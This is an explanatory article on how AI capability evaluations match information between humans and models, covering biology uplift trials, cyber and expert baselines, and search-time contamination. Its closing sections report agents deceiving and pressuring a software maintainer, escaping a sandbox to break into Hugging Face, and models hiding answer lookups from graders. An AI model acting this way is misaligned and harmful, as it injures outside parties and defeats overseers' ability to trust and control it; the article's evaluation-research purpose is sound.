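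Both groups could use search engines, research databases, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post, and could not ask anyone for help by email or chat. Firewalls also blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries above search results. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

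Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

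The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. In DNA assembly, the AI group did slightly worse, with 16% against 18%. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

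Hong and colleagues do not report whether the models could search the web. Search matters less here than it would for a model working alone, because people in the AI group could find a page themselves and paste it into the conversation. But they had to realise that the model needed it, whereas a model with search might have looked up a reagent that it would otherwise have guessed.

Participants also held back information that only they had. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the OpenAI or Google models, so those models had only a novice's written description of what was happening in the dish. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. The trials may therefore underestimate what more practised users could do. More images might not have helped much, though, because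 the number uploaded did not predict success in cell culture.

### An attacker who already has a protocol

The trial's result does not directly apply to an attacker who already has a protocol, because finding one was part of the participants' work. The AI group had an advantage in the early stages, when a protocol would be most useful. More of its members started each task, and they first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner. A protocol would have given the control group much of the same early advantage, which could have reduced the uplift.

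It could also have increased the uplift. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong reagents, so the AI group requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group. With a reliable protocol in its context, a model might have made fewer of these mistakes and adapted the steps to the materials available. The trial cannot show which effect would be larger. Splitting the same 153 people into four groups, as in the worked example, would have left about 38 in each, with only about two per group completing the core tasks.

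Participants also could not ask other people for help, whereas in real life novices can post a question on a forum or email a supplier. The ban applied to both groups, so it did not bias the comparison between them. But if control participants had been able to ask other people, they might have done better, and the models might have added less.

Matching the groups could also affect how people interpret future trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of this trial, in which models multiplied success by five, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the worked example, the unmatched comparison also shows a fivefold increase, from 10 people to 50, but the matched comparisons show a threefold increase without the folder and a 1.25-fold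 increase with it.

### Large uplift on written tasks, except when both groups had the paper

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. The AI group could also use several leading models from 2025.

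One of these tools, Gemini Deep Research, searches the web by itself and writes a report. Participants could request one report an hour and used the tool on 37.5% of the AI group's tasks. The overall result combines tasks with and without the tool, so it does not show how much the automated searching contributed.

The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This appears to be a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), because the paper gives its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly 3.5 times as high. This is still a large effect, and much clearer than any in the laboratory trial.

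Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions, alternating between having the models and not having them. This design makes the groups similar, since each person is compared with themselves. But someone who learns a fact from a model on one question may use it on the next question, without the model. Any such carryover would have raised the control scores and made the uplift look smaller.

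Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while assisted novices averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. They had several strong models and the internet, so a shortage of information is unlikely to explain their lower scores on the other tests. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the novices may have rejected good answers.

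There was no uplift on one set of tasks, a long six-part virology design problem. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both groups the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore didn't need to search the literature and only had to interpret the paper.

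Some evidence supports this explanation. Models working on the problem alone, with web access but without the paper, consistently found the right literature, and could presumably have done the same for a novice. The participants' background doesn't seem to be the reason. People from the same pool, who had science backgrounds and could program, also did a DNA-fragment task for which the study mentions no such paper. On that task, the AI group scored 77.8% and the control group 16.7%.

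However, only about 15 people worked on the virology problem, so chance could have hidden a moderate uplift. Refusals may also have held back the AI group, since two of the four models that the researchers tested alone refused most or all of the prompts. The experiment covered only the row with the folder in the worked example. Testing the explanation would require two more groups to attempt the same problem without the paper, one with models and one without.

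### Smaller trials and trials with trained biologists

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, also involved hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria. One group had an AI reasoning model and the control group had only the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Even if four of five people had succeeded with the model and one of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in ten.

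Anthropic has run several trials that assess written plans. Anthropic believes it should measure a model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which for biology is the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The uplift in such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, according to Zhang and colleagues.

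In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a protocol for the virology task described earlier, and graders checked it for the same 18 critical failures. The control group of six had only the internet, while ten people used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used Claude Mythos Preview. The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than the control group's. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one from the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures.

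In this trial the models had search and research tools, so the AI group could search by hand or have the model do it. If those tools reached documents that an ordinary search engine does not, part of the uplift came from better access to documents. A stricter comparison would give the control group the same databases.

The trial also compared models with each other. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for Mythos Preview. That gap measures how much the newer model adds for someone who already has the older one, which is a more realistic starting point than having no AI. An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. But the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may not be due to the models.

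In the same round of testing, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview with web search and asked them to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. It reports no control group for this exercise. Graders instead judged how much the model had contributed to each plan, and found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. That judgement depends on the graders' guess about what the same biologists would have written with only a search engine.

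The best-known trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because their results are weak evidence about models released two years later. RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to plan a biological attack and compared those that had only the internet with those that also had a model. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with students and trained biologists, using GPT-4. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, but the two established the internet-only control group as the usual design.

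### What each group could read, search and ask

The table lists the sources available to each group. In the AI column, "the same" means the sources in the control column.

| Trial | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | The internet | The same, plus a model |
| OpenAI, 2024 | The internet | The same, plus GPT-4 |
| Future of Life Institute's account of Anthropic's 2025 weapons-acquisition trial | Basic internet resources | The same, plus Claude without safeguards |
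| Romero-Severson and colleagues, bench pilot | The internet | An AI reasoning model |
| Hong and colleagues, bench trial | Web search, databases, textbooks and videos; forums to read only; no email, chat or AI; no protocols supplied | The same, plus models from three companies; the models' own search settings not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, most tasks | Web search and other sources, without AI | The same, plus several models and an automated web researcher |
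| Zhang and colleagues, long virology problem | The same as for their other tasks, plus the key paper | The same, plus the models and web researcher |
| Anthropic, virology protocol, 2026 | The internet | A Claude model with search and research tools |
| Anthropic, catastrophic scenario, 2026 | No control group reported | Claude Mythos Preview with web search |

Two groups with equal access to the internet may still read different pages, and researchers should not try to prevent this. If a model finds a useful paper that the control group misses, that is part of the uplift the model provides. Giving the control group every page the model found would remove that part of the uplift. The result would still be useful, but it would apply only to an attacker who already had those pages.

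Blocking AI summaries keeps the control group free of AI but makes it less typical of people who use search engines today. A trial with such a control group measures the total effect of having AI. To measure what a new model adds to the AI that people already use, the control group needs an older model, as in Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6.

### If people can search too, what does the model add?

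O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the user could have found the same information by searching. If they are right, a control group with a search engine should do about as well as a group that also has a model.

On written tasks, control groups often don't get the same information as participants who use a model. The control group in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had the whole web and still answered only about 5% of questions correctly. This doesn't clearly show that they missed information available online, because some of the answers may not be there. In those cases the model may have used knowledge from its training or worked the answer out, which a search engine could not have done for the control group.

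Anthropic's protocol trial is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the method was already published and the participants were trained biologists. They should have been able to find and read the relevant papers, yet those who had Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols. But the control group was small, and 16 hours is short for a difficult literature search.

The long virology problem, where the uplift disappeared once both groups had the paper, can be used to support both the argument and the opposite view. If the paper removed the uplift, finding it was much of what the model could have added. A novice who can search for anything may still not know the name of the method or recognise the right paper among the results. The model would then add much less for an attacker who already has the paper.

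After finding a document, the user must select the relevant details. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models sped up the search more than they improved the selection. The AI group made fewer internet searches and requested materials sooner, but did not choose the correct materials more often. Newer models may be more accurate, in which case an old trial would underestimate how much they help with selection.

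The evidence on whether models help people apply what they find is mixed. Zhang and colleagues used AI models to classify participants' written responses. Corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common in responses from the AI group, while the amount of independent research did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that correcting errors may explain more of the uplift than gathering information. But when participants named the most useful kind of help, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% finding information and only 12% detecting errors. People may not notice which help mattered most, and the AI classifier may have been wrong.

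The control group may already have the best source for learning physical skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can demonstrate cell handling in a way that text cannot, and anyone can find them with a search engine. This may be one reason models helped less with laboratory work than with written tasks.

The user's prior knowledge should matter too. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that people are also worse at spotting errors outside their own field, so the help may have seemed better than it was. Controlled trials could check this by giving novices and experts the same task, documents and search access.

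The argument that people can search too is also more plausible when they have plenty of time. Given months, a determined person might find and understand most of what a model could provide in an afternoon, so the model would mainly save time. The best evidence on this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. The AI group's scores rose over time on most sets of tasks, while the control group's barely changed. A few more hours with a search engine therefore helped these novices little, but the trial was too short to show what they could have learned in months.

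## Are models and human experts compared on the same information?

An uplift trial compares two groups of people, whereas a human baseline compares people with a model working alone. Claims that a model has reached expert level are mostly based on human baselines.

Two groups of people with the same search engine have roughly the same access to information, but a model and an expert can differ in their instructions, tools and prior knowledge. Each difference can widen or narrow the gap between their scores.

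Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts score 30% on a biology test from memory and 50% with a search engine, while a model scores 40% from memory and 55% with search. If only the experts can search, they lead by ten points. But the model would lead by five points if both could search, and by ten if neither could. Letting only the experts search therefore shifts the gap in their favor by 15 points compared with letting both search, because the model loses the benefit of search, and by 20 points compared with letting neither search, because only the experts gain that benefit.

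### Virologists with internet access

The Virology Capabilities Test is the troubleshooting test on which Anthropic's models overtook experts. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the test, told Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a typical question names the virus, the cell type and the conditions, then describes what has gone wrong. Models and experts therefore start from the same account of the failure.

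SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The experts had internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. They also answered only questions in the specialties they had named, whereas o3 had to cover the whole field. Both conditions favoured the experts, yet o3 outscored 94% of them when SecureBio compared results on the same questions.

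SecureBio does not say in its announcement whether the models could search, but separate runs suggest they didn't need to. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that top models beat the expert baseline on the text-only questions without tools, and that o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. A fair open-book comparison would therefore probably show the same lead or a larger one.

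The difference might be small, because SecureBio had removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This makes it less likely that either side's score depended heavily on search, though search could still have helped the experts, who would know better what to look for.

Experts also took the test individually, while the correct answers are those that several virologists agreed on. SecureBio's author recalls asking multiple colleagues for advice whenever an experiment failed. An expert with a search engine but no colleagues has less information than a working virologist normally does, so the experts' 22.1% score may understate what a laboratory could do.

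SecureBio also matched experts to their specialties in a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The same report gives the Beam model's score on the text-only questions in the older virology test, which leaves out the 172 of its now 279 questions that require images. That score should be compared with an expert score on the same text-only questions, not with the experts' overall score of 22.1%.

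### Biologists with tools and models without them

The mismatch was larger in *LAB-Bench*, the test of practical research skills. Rodriques (2024) explained when announcing it that people could use any tools they had except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Every model scored far below the human baseline, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat it on one measure of reading tables.

In four of the eight categories, many tasks require tools for finding papers, searching databases, opening supplementary files or manipulating DNA sequences. A model without search can only guess what a database entry contains, so its low score there mostly reflects the test conditions. This biased the comparison strongly in favour of people. But the lack of tools cannot explain why most models also scored well below people on figures, tables and protocols, where tools weren't necessary.

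One part of LAB-Bench, a set of 41 multi-step questions about cloning DNA, was probably biased in the models' favour. Each question should take a trained biologist at least ten minutes, but the human participants often decided that the questions weren't worth their time, and Rodriques warned that the human baseline might be unreasonably low. By 2025, top models had exceeded that baseline without tools. Some of that apparent success may be due to biologists who gave up early, and giving models and humans the same documents would not have corrected for this.

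Rodriques expected models to improve significantly once they had the right tools. The successor test, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), allows a partial check because it ran models with and without web search and code execution. Tools helped substantially with finding papers, patents and clinical trials. Database questions remained among the hardest even with tools, although the new ones also cover more obscure entries. So for databases, the lack of search in 2024 was probably only part of the problem.

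Laurent and colleagues also wrote questions about figures and tables in three versions: the model receives the image, receives the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Scores fell from each version to the next. If a person had received the image while the model had to find the paper, a tester could easily have mistaken the difference in scores for a human advantage in reading figures and tables.

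### Ten professionals on a university network

A test published in December 2025 came much closer to giving humans and AI agents the same information (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts (connected machines) in 12 subnets. Unlike the simulated networks described earlier, these were in daily use and nobody had planted the flaws.

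The human professionals and AI agents received the same list of address ranges, accounts with a student's permissions, and a virtual machine with standard security software. Neither side's instructions included a map of the network, source code or a list of known flaws. The professionals had a slight advantage in instructions because they also had an introductory video call, could ask questions, and received advice such as to look for severe flaws first. Most agents got one written prompt, and two could accept only the address list.

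The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one model to direct a group of others. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the professionals' limit of ten hours of active work. Participants earned points for each flaw based on its severity and technical difficulty.

| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
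| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten professionals, while the same model in OpenAI's Codex agent beat only two. Both had the same instructions, so the difference probably comes from the software around the model. Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

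Lin and colleagues report that the only person who beat ARTEMIS did significant reconnaissance of the network from outside before receiving the virtual machine, and that this familiarity sped up their work. The preparation didn't count towards the ten-hour limit. We can't know whether they would have won without it, but it gave them an advantage over ARTEMIS in the contest for first place.

Information from the human professionals may also have shaped the AI agent. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS with the second-best professional and say they used this analysis to design a second version of the agent. They don't make clear whether that version is one of the two in the ranking. If it is, its design benefited from an analysis of how a skilled person attacked the same network, even if nobody told the agent about a specific flaw.

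The researchers acknowledge that ten people and one network are too few for a statistical test. The models are also now more than a year old, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The ranking is stronger evidence that an agent could compete with professionals under these conditions than that it outperformed eight or nine of them.

### Hints about the flaws that ARTEMIS missed

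Lin and colleagues then checked whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that people had found but it had missed. They used the GPT-5 version and gave it up to two hours per run, with five levels of hints. The lowest level identified only the host to examine.

In the results table, ARTEMIS found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints, two with low hints, none at the fourth level and one when it knew only the host. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the results for one flaw differently, which would make the totals four at the highest level and none at the lowest. They conclude that the agent had trouble recognising the flaws, not exploiting them.

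That is plausible, since ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once, and it fits the earlier finding that an agent may fail at a flaw it could exploit if somebody described it. However, each flaw was tested only once at each level, so a single lucky run could change the pattern. Knowing only the host helped little. The agent often submitted a minor flaw on the right machine and moved on.

The extra flaws found with hints don't belong in the ranking, because the professionals received no hints. Most of the professionals had also missed flaws that someone else found. A fair ranking with hints would require giving people the same hints.

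### A maintainer's memory

The winner's earlier reconnaissance is a small example of a general problem, which is that people remember things no tester gave them. Somebody who has worked on a system for years may need no documents at all. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge "context", meaning information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a programmer who maintains some software might guess the cause of a bug because they remember a similar one.

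To see how much context matters, researchers at METR took real tasks from one of their own code repositories. They compared the repository's regular maintainers with skilled contractors who had never seen the code. Maintainers graded the work, giving 1 if it was ready to use and 0.25 if it still needed changes.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
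| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Change a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| Second half of a two-part task | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 | 14 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

The maintainers needed 35 minutes for all four tasks, while the contractors needed almost six hours and left one unfinished. Both groups were competent programmers, and much of the difference came from what the maintainers already knew.

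This changes how capable a model looks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Using the geometric means of the times above, a model that completed half of such tasks would have a horizon of about 7 minutes if the tester used the maintainers' times and about 87 minutes if the tester used the contractors'. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the twelvefold difference equals about two years of progress.

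The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but three models from 2024 failed in all of about 30 attempts. The models resembled newcomers, but they struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and methods in the code, while the models knew those but had trouble with the large amount of surrounding code. A manual for the tools might therefore have helped the contractors a lot and the models hardly at all.

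The evidence is a few tasks from one repository, so the twelvefold figure could be very different elsewhere. But it is hardly surprising that maintainers are faster than contractors, and METR takes this into account. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for somebody who already knows the project. In a cyberattack, a stranger is closer to the contractor and an insider is closer to the maintainer. A model that can do work that takes a stranger 80 minutes may therefore save an insider only five.

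Written documents can't fully close this gap. In a test on open-source software, METR (2025) set up working environments so that agents would start in a similar position to the maintainers. It also considered whether the task descriptions relied on emails or chats that the agents couldn't see, and was confident that the agents could solve the tasks without them. But the agents still lacked a maintainer's memory of the project.

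### Published recommendations and common practice

The usual recommendation is to test people and models under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to external tools as the model, including search if the model has it. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Such a sample suits a comparison with people in general, but a test of expert virology should compare the model with virologists.

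Other guidance focuses on what testers disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, written after consulting 23 experts. It asks testers to describe who the human participants were, how they were recruited, how their performance was elicited, and how their test differed from the model's. Citing Wei and colleagues (2025), it criticises reports that call a model "above human average" without defining the level of expertise. Readers need to know both the participants' expertise and their test conditions, since an expert without a search engine and a student with one could get the same score.

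Companies don't consistently follow such advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that developers included many details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether. The problem extends beyond dangerous-capability tests. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmark reports on models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people.

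Information is easiest to match when neither the models nor the people can look anything up. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of easy questions, allowed people pen and paper but not search, calculators or AI, to match the models' conditions. They answered 80.3% of the original questions correctly. The researchers then removed questions that fewer than three of four people had solved, which raised human accuracy to 90.8% on the final set.

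Comparisons are harder to interpret when the human experts can use AI assistants. METR barred these assistants for some of the tasks behind its time horizons but allowed them for others, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have inflated the human scores where they were allowed. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, people worked under conditions matched to the agent's "as closely as practicable" but could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the same model the agent ran on. The agent was therefore compared with a person using its own model, who is much harder to beat than a person working alone.

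### Should both sides get identical documents?

People and agents given the same documents don't have an equal chance to use them. If testers had added a 100,000-word manual to the university test, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed almost seven of the ten hours to finish it, whereas an agent could have searched it in seconds. The professionals would have skimmed the manual and might have missed the important page. The agent's advantage would have come from reading speed and would have been weak evidence of its skill at finding flaws.

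In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of finding obscure information on Korean topics, people could use any ordinary search engine and had 30 minutes per question. They answered 9 of 60 questions correctly, got 7 wrong and left 44 blank. They had used the full half hour on every question they left blank, so they may have run out of time. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same questions correctly. This is good evidence that the model finds more in half an hour than a person does, but it tells us little about what a determined person could find in a week.

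Sometimes only one side can use the information that both are given. The professionals and ARTEMIS had the address of each machine on the university network from the start. Eighty percent of the professionals found a serious flaw through a remote-control page that required clicking in a browser, but ARTEMIS worked through text commands and missed it at first. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server, but none of the professionals did because its outdated encryption stopped modern browsers from loading the page.

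An alternative is to match preparation instead of documents. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with 24 experts at designing AI experiments. Before the test, they paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review of it. The models got no preparation time, since they had presumably learned much of the literature in training and could use the internet. During the test, both sides had the same computing and time budgets and the same assistant to write the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, still reached results comparable to the experts' with less than half the computing time.

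The experts' preparation makes that result more convincing. Without it, a sceptic could have said that the model won only because its training covered more material. But the preparation also meant that the two sides no longer had the same information, and nobody can say exactly how 4 to 16 hours of reading compares with a model's training.

The right approach depends on the claim. To show that a model reasons better than an expert about a set of facts, a tester should give both the same facts, in a form each can use, and enough time to read them. If the claim is that an attacker could replace a hired expert with a model, it makes more sense to give each side what it would have in practice. The expert would have years of experience and perhaps weeks of reconnaissance, and the model would have search and whatever files the attacker owned. This comparison would be deliberately unequal, but closer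 to the choice the attacker faces.

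## Why do testers still withhold documents or internet access?

A real attacker would let a model search the web, but a model with live search can find a test's answers instead of working them out. The web also changes, which makes scores hard to repeat. Some documents an attacker would want are too dangerous to hand out. An agent with internet access can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test, as two incidents in July 2026 showed.

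### Answers that turn up in search

A model with internet access can contaminate a test by finding the answers online, even if the test was kept out of its training data. Han and colleagues (2025), who first formally described this problem, detected it by checking whether an agent's search results led to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and test questions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, point out that this check misses answers on forums and exam-preparation sites, and that a page on Hugging Face may not contain the answer. They instead examined the text the agents retrieved. A program measured how much of the question's wording appeared in it, and a language model judged whether it also gave the answer. On one hand-checked set of questions, this method found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

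Most of their results come from testing Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set taken from medical exams, the agent came across the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. It scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. When it found a leaked answer, it got the question right more than 95% of the time. If it would otherwise have scored its no-search average on those questions, the leaks account for about six of the 15 points that search added. The rest presumably came from ordinary research or from leaks that the method missed.

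Wang and colleagues put the score inflation at up to 4%, a figure that appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its search results included no site linked to the test. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could have added two points at most. The comparison is also valid only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the set with the most leaks, the same comparison suggests no inflation, perhaps because the agent searched longer on hard questions and so found more sites linked to the test.

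The contamination rate also depends on the agent, so a tester can't assume that the rate measured on one agent applies to another. On MedQA, another set of exam questions, Tongyi found the answer for about 3% of questions, whereas Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 questions sampled.

Testers also cannot rely on the agent to reveal where it found an answer. After its July incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs. Most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in version history, the record of past changes to a program's code. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their output to hide this from automated graders. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Testers need such logs to detect contamination.

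### What blocking a site also removes

The usual remedy is to block the sites that hold the answers, as OpenAI did in its test on altered versions of published protocols.

A protocol repository holds many protocols besides the one in the test, some of which might help with the same problem. Someone using the model at home could read all of them, so a test that blocks the repository understates how well the model could help that person troubleshoot a published protocol. The score is a better guide to unpublished protocols, since there is no original to find, but it still leaves out whatever the model could have learned from similar published ones.

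Blocking websites removes more useful material in cyber tests. Blocking GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hides many public test sets, but it also removes security tools and the source code of the programs that attackers target. Testers should block published exploits, the issue behind Rohlf's objection to the 2024 one-day result, if they want to learn whether a model can work out an attack, but leave them available if they want to learn what a novice could do with the model.

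Lists of blocked sites are also incomplete. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, the answer was on Chegg, a homework-help site that a tester might not think to block. Blocking individual pages leaves more of the web available than blocking whole sites, but it also lets through more copies of the answers. A private test, or one with newly written questions, avoids most of the problem, but its questions are harder for outsiders to check.

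### Search results that change

Suppose a tester gives a model a task with live search in March and gives a newer model the same task in September. If someone published a solution in June, the newer model may score higher because it found that page. The tester can rerun the older model in September only if that model is still available, and no one can run the newer model on the web as it was in March.

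Wang and colleagues found stronger signs of contamination in older question sets, probably because websites had had more time to copy them. Scores with live search may therefore drift upwards even if models don't improve. They may also change because useful pages disappear and search engines change how they rank results.

Saving every query and page lets other people see what an agent read, but they still can't repeat the test with another model, because it would probably write different queries and need pages that nobody saved.

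How much repeatability matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding whether to release a model next week needs to know what the model can do with today's web, and an unrepeatable score may be enough for that. Comparing models over several years requires a fixed set of pages.

### Documents that are dangerous in themselves

A realistic test might require an expert to collect the best papers on a dangerous subject, put them in order and fill the gaps between them. The collection could help an attacker even without a model. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of their biology training data. They described their training method only in general terms and did not release the trained model.

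Unfixed software flaws raise the same problem. Heldt and colleagues kept their test inputs and detailed scoring rules private and replaced software names with labels such as "ENV-A". This protects the software's users but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

The danger of releasing information usually fades faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Once most users have installed a fix, a tester can publish the flaw and the documents about it with much less risk. Nobody can issue a fix for a biological method, so testers often use tasks about harmless organisms instead. These tasks require much of the same reasoning, but they would not reveal whether a model lacks a fact that matters only for the dangerous organism.

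Internet access makes dangerous documents harder to protect. Heldt and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents copied private test data into a public dataset during the July incident. An agent given both dangerous documents and internet access could leak the documents in the same way, so a tester may have to withhold one or the other.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were also off.

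In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

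Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent events. The rate of 10 in 122 is also a poor guide to other tests, which may use different models, tasks and instructions.

AISI had given the agents the connection, so they did not break out of the test environment. But some of them had also received a wrong task description, which led them to believe they could solve the challenge only by exceeding its intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents behaved this way with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told.

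The open internet connection also made the test results less reliable. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used the accounts. They had the same official instructions as the earlier agents but more information, so their runs were no longer independent attempts.

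AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which had been the default in its cyber tests. It is also adding finer controls on where agents can connect, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. In July, it discovered the problem only because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

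On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service that stored copies of public packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet, then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test.

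According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. They used these and flaws in the site's systems to break into its production servers between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had described the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing which model was behind it. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

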